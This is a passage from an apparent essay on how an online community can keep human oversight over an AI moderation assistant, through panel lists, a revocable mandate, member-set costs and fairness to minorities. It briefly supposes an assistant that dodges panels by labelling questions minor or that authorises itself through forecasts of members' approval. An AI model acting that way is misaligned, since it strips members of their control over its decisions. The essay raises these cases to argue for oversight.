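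The weak point is deciding which cases are on the list. A "permanent ban" is easy to recognise, but "a post that raises a serious question of values" is not, and an assistant that sorts the cases can avoid panels by classifying the question as minor. Caputo's three kinds of decision would be hard to use as a list because people disagree about where settled criteria end and value choices begin. The community should define its list by things a member can see, such as the penalty or a request from the post's author.

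### A mandate the community can withdraw

With a standing mandate, the community votes once to let the assistant decide a class of cases, and can revoke that power. This addresses the problem in Dan and Eve's case. If they had agreed beforehand that a machine could settle all their bets by forecasting the coin, Eve would have a right to the $50 even though nobody tossed it. Likewise, the community's members would have carried out a procedure when they voted to give the assistant its authority.

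In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study how collective choices could guide the development of AI systems. The first choice they list is whether to use an AI system for a given purpose at all, and they point out that the people affected may decide against it.

A vote on a mandate is worth holding even if many people take part. If 1,001 members vote and each spends as much time as a panel member would, the vote takes as much time as 91 panels, for a loss of about 4.6. Letting the assistant decide the clear posts saves 28 a year compared with sending them to panels, so the savings would far exceed the loss even if the community voted every year.

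If the mandate requires the assistant to decide as a panel would, panels remain the standard, and audits can show whether the assistant is following its instructions. If the mandate instead makes whatever the assistant decides correct by definition, the assistant has the same unlimited discretion as the scorer in Hart's invented game. A community that wants to keep its panels' authority should choose the first wording.

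The community should also specify when the mandate ends. Caputo proposes that if an update to a government AI system effectively amends the rule the system applies, the agency should have to go through the process for changing a rule. The community could adopt a similar test and suspend the mandate after any update that changes more than, say, 2% of the assistant's decisions on a fixed set of old posts. An expiry date would also help, because without one, members who want to end the mandate have to organise a vote, while its supporters don't have to do anything to keep it.

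A penalty for deciding alone affects how often the assistant does so, but unlike the mandate, it doesn't establish who allowed the assistant to decide, on what terms, or who can stop it. The mandate, however, doesn't give anyone a hearing on a particular post. The community could fill much of that gap by adding a short list of cases that always go to a panel, and keep the penalty for cases that neither the mandate nor the list covers.

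A perfect assistant might know that the members would approve the mandate, but it still couldn't skip the vote on it. If a forecast of their approval were enough, the assistant could authorise itself to rely on its own forecasts without any member having agreed. So even someone who thinks most individual panels are unnecessary has reason to insist on this vote.

### Who sets the costs?

The members also have to choose the numbers, because the burden of convening them, the stakes of each kind of mistake and the loss from deciding alone are all value judgements. Bachmann and colleagues argue that choosing what a system optimises involves trade-offs between competing goals, so those affected should have a say in it. But asking the members for the numbers also takes time. To decide whether that is worthwhile, someone has to judge how valuable the members' time is and how bad it would be to get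 the numbers wrong, and these are value judgements too.

The regress matters less in practice than it seems to, because the rule often doesn't need precise numbers. With the community's three groups of posts, the rule calls for panels on only the doubtful and hard posts whenever convening a panel counts as between 0.01 and 0.08 of a wrong decision. A member who would accept 13 panels to prevent one wrong decision and a member who would accept 99 would therefore send the same posts to panels. The assistant can tell the members this before they vote. Caputo similarly recommends that AI show people the trade-offs in value choices and who would win or lose, then leave the choice to them.

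If the exact number does matter, the members need a way to combine their answers. Suppose five of them would accept 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 panels to prevent one wrong decision. The average is 35 panels, which implies a convening cost of about 0.029, but converting each answer to a cost before averaging gives 0.077. The middle answer is 20 panels, or 0.05, in either order. It would also beat any other number in a straight majority vote, provided each member prefers numbers closer to their own.

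One vote can settle such numbers for thousands of posts, but not permanently, because part of the convening cost is a matter of fact that the members can get wrong. Suppose they chose to convene up to 20 panels to prevent one wrong decision, believing that a panel takes an hour. Each panel has eleven people, so the members were in effect willing to spend 220 hours. If panels take two hours, each one uses 22 hours, the convening cost is 22/220, or 0.10, and the assistant should decide the 200 doubtful posts itself. Keeping the old number would add a loss of 4 a year. The community can avoid this by voting on the 220 hours, which is the value judgement, and measuring how long panels take.

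### When the vote leaves people out

A majority can also set the stakes badly for a minority. Suppose a slang word insults 5% of members, who count a missed removal as a loss of 20, while everyone else counts it as a loss of 1. The median is 1, as it would be without the minority, but the average is 1.95. If there is a 4% chance that a panel would remove a post, leaving it up has an expected loss of 0.04 at the median stake, so the assistant leaves it up without a panel. At the average stake, the expected loss is 0.078, so the assistant convenes a panel.

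Averaging accounts for how strongly people feel, but it rewards exaggeration. The community could instead give some groups more weight on certain questions. Bachmann and colleagues accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set them. But someone has to choose the council, and if the whole community does so by majority vote, the majority can outvote the 5% again.

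Panels have the same weakness. If the community picks eleven members at random, there is a 57% chance that nobody from the group is on the panel. That panel has still followed the rules, so its verdict is right by the community's own standard. An assistant that predicts these verdicts perfectly will overlook whatever the panels overlook, and its audits will show no errors.

Korsgaard's argument gives one way to stop the regress. People who need to act together have to start with some procedure, and they can use the one they already accept to set the costs, review them and improve the procedure itself. But this works only for people who accept that procedure. Rawls holds that a procedure can make its results fair only if the conditions around it are fair. People the community shut out, such as non-members attacked in its posts, can reasonably deny that those conditions were fair.

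The community can't answer them by holding another vote without them or by forecasting how they would have voted. It could include them in setting the stakes, send all posts about them to a panel, and give them seats on that panel. The assistant's old forecasts would then be a poor guide, because it learned from panels that never included these people.
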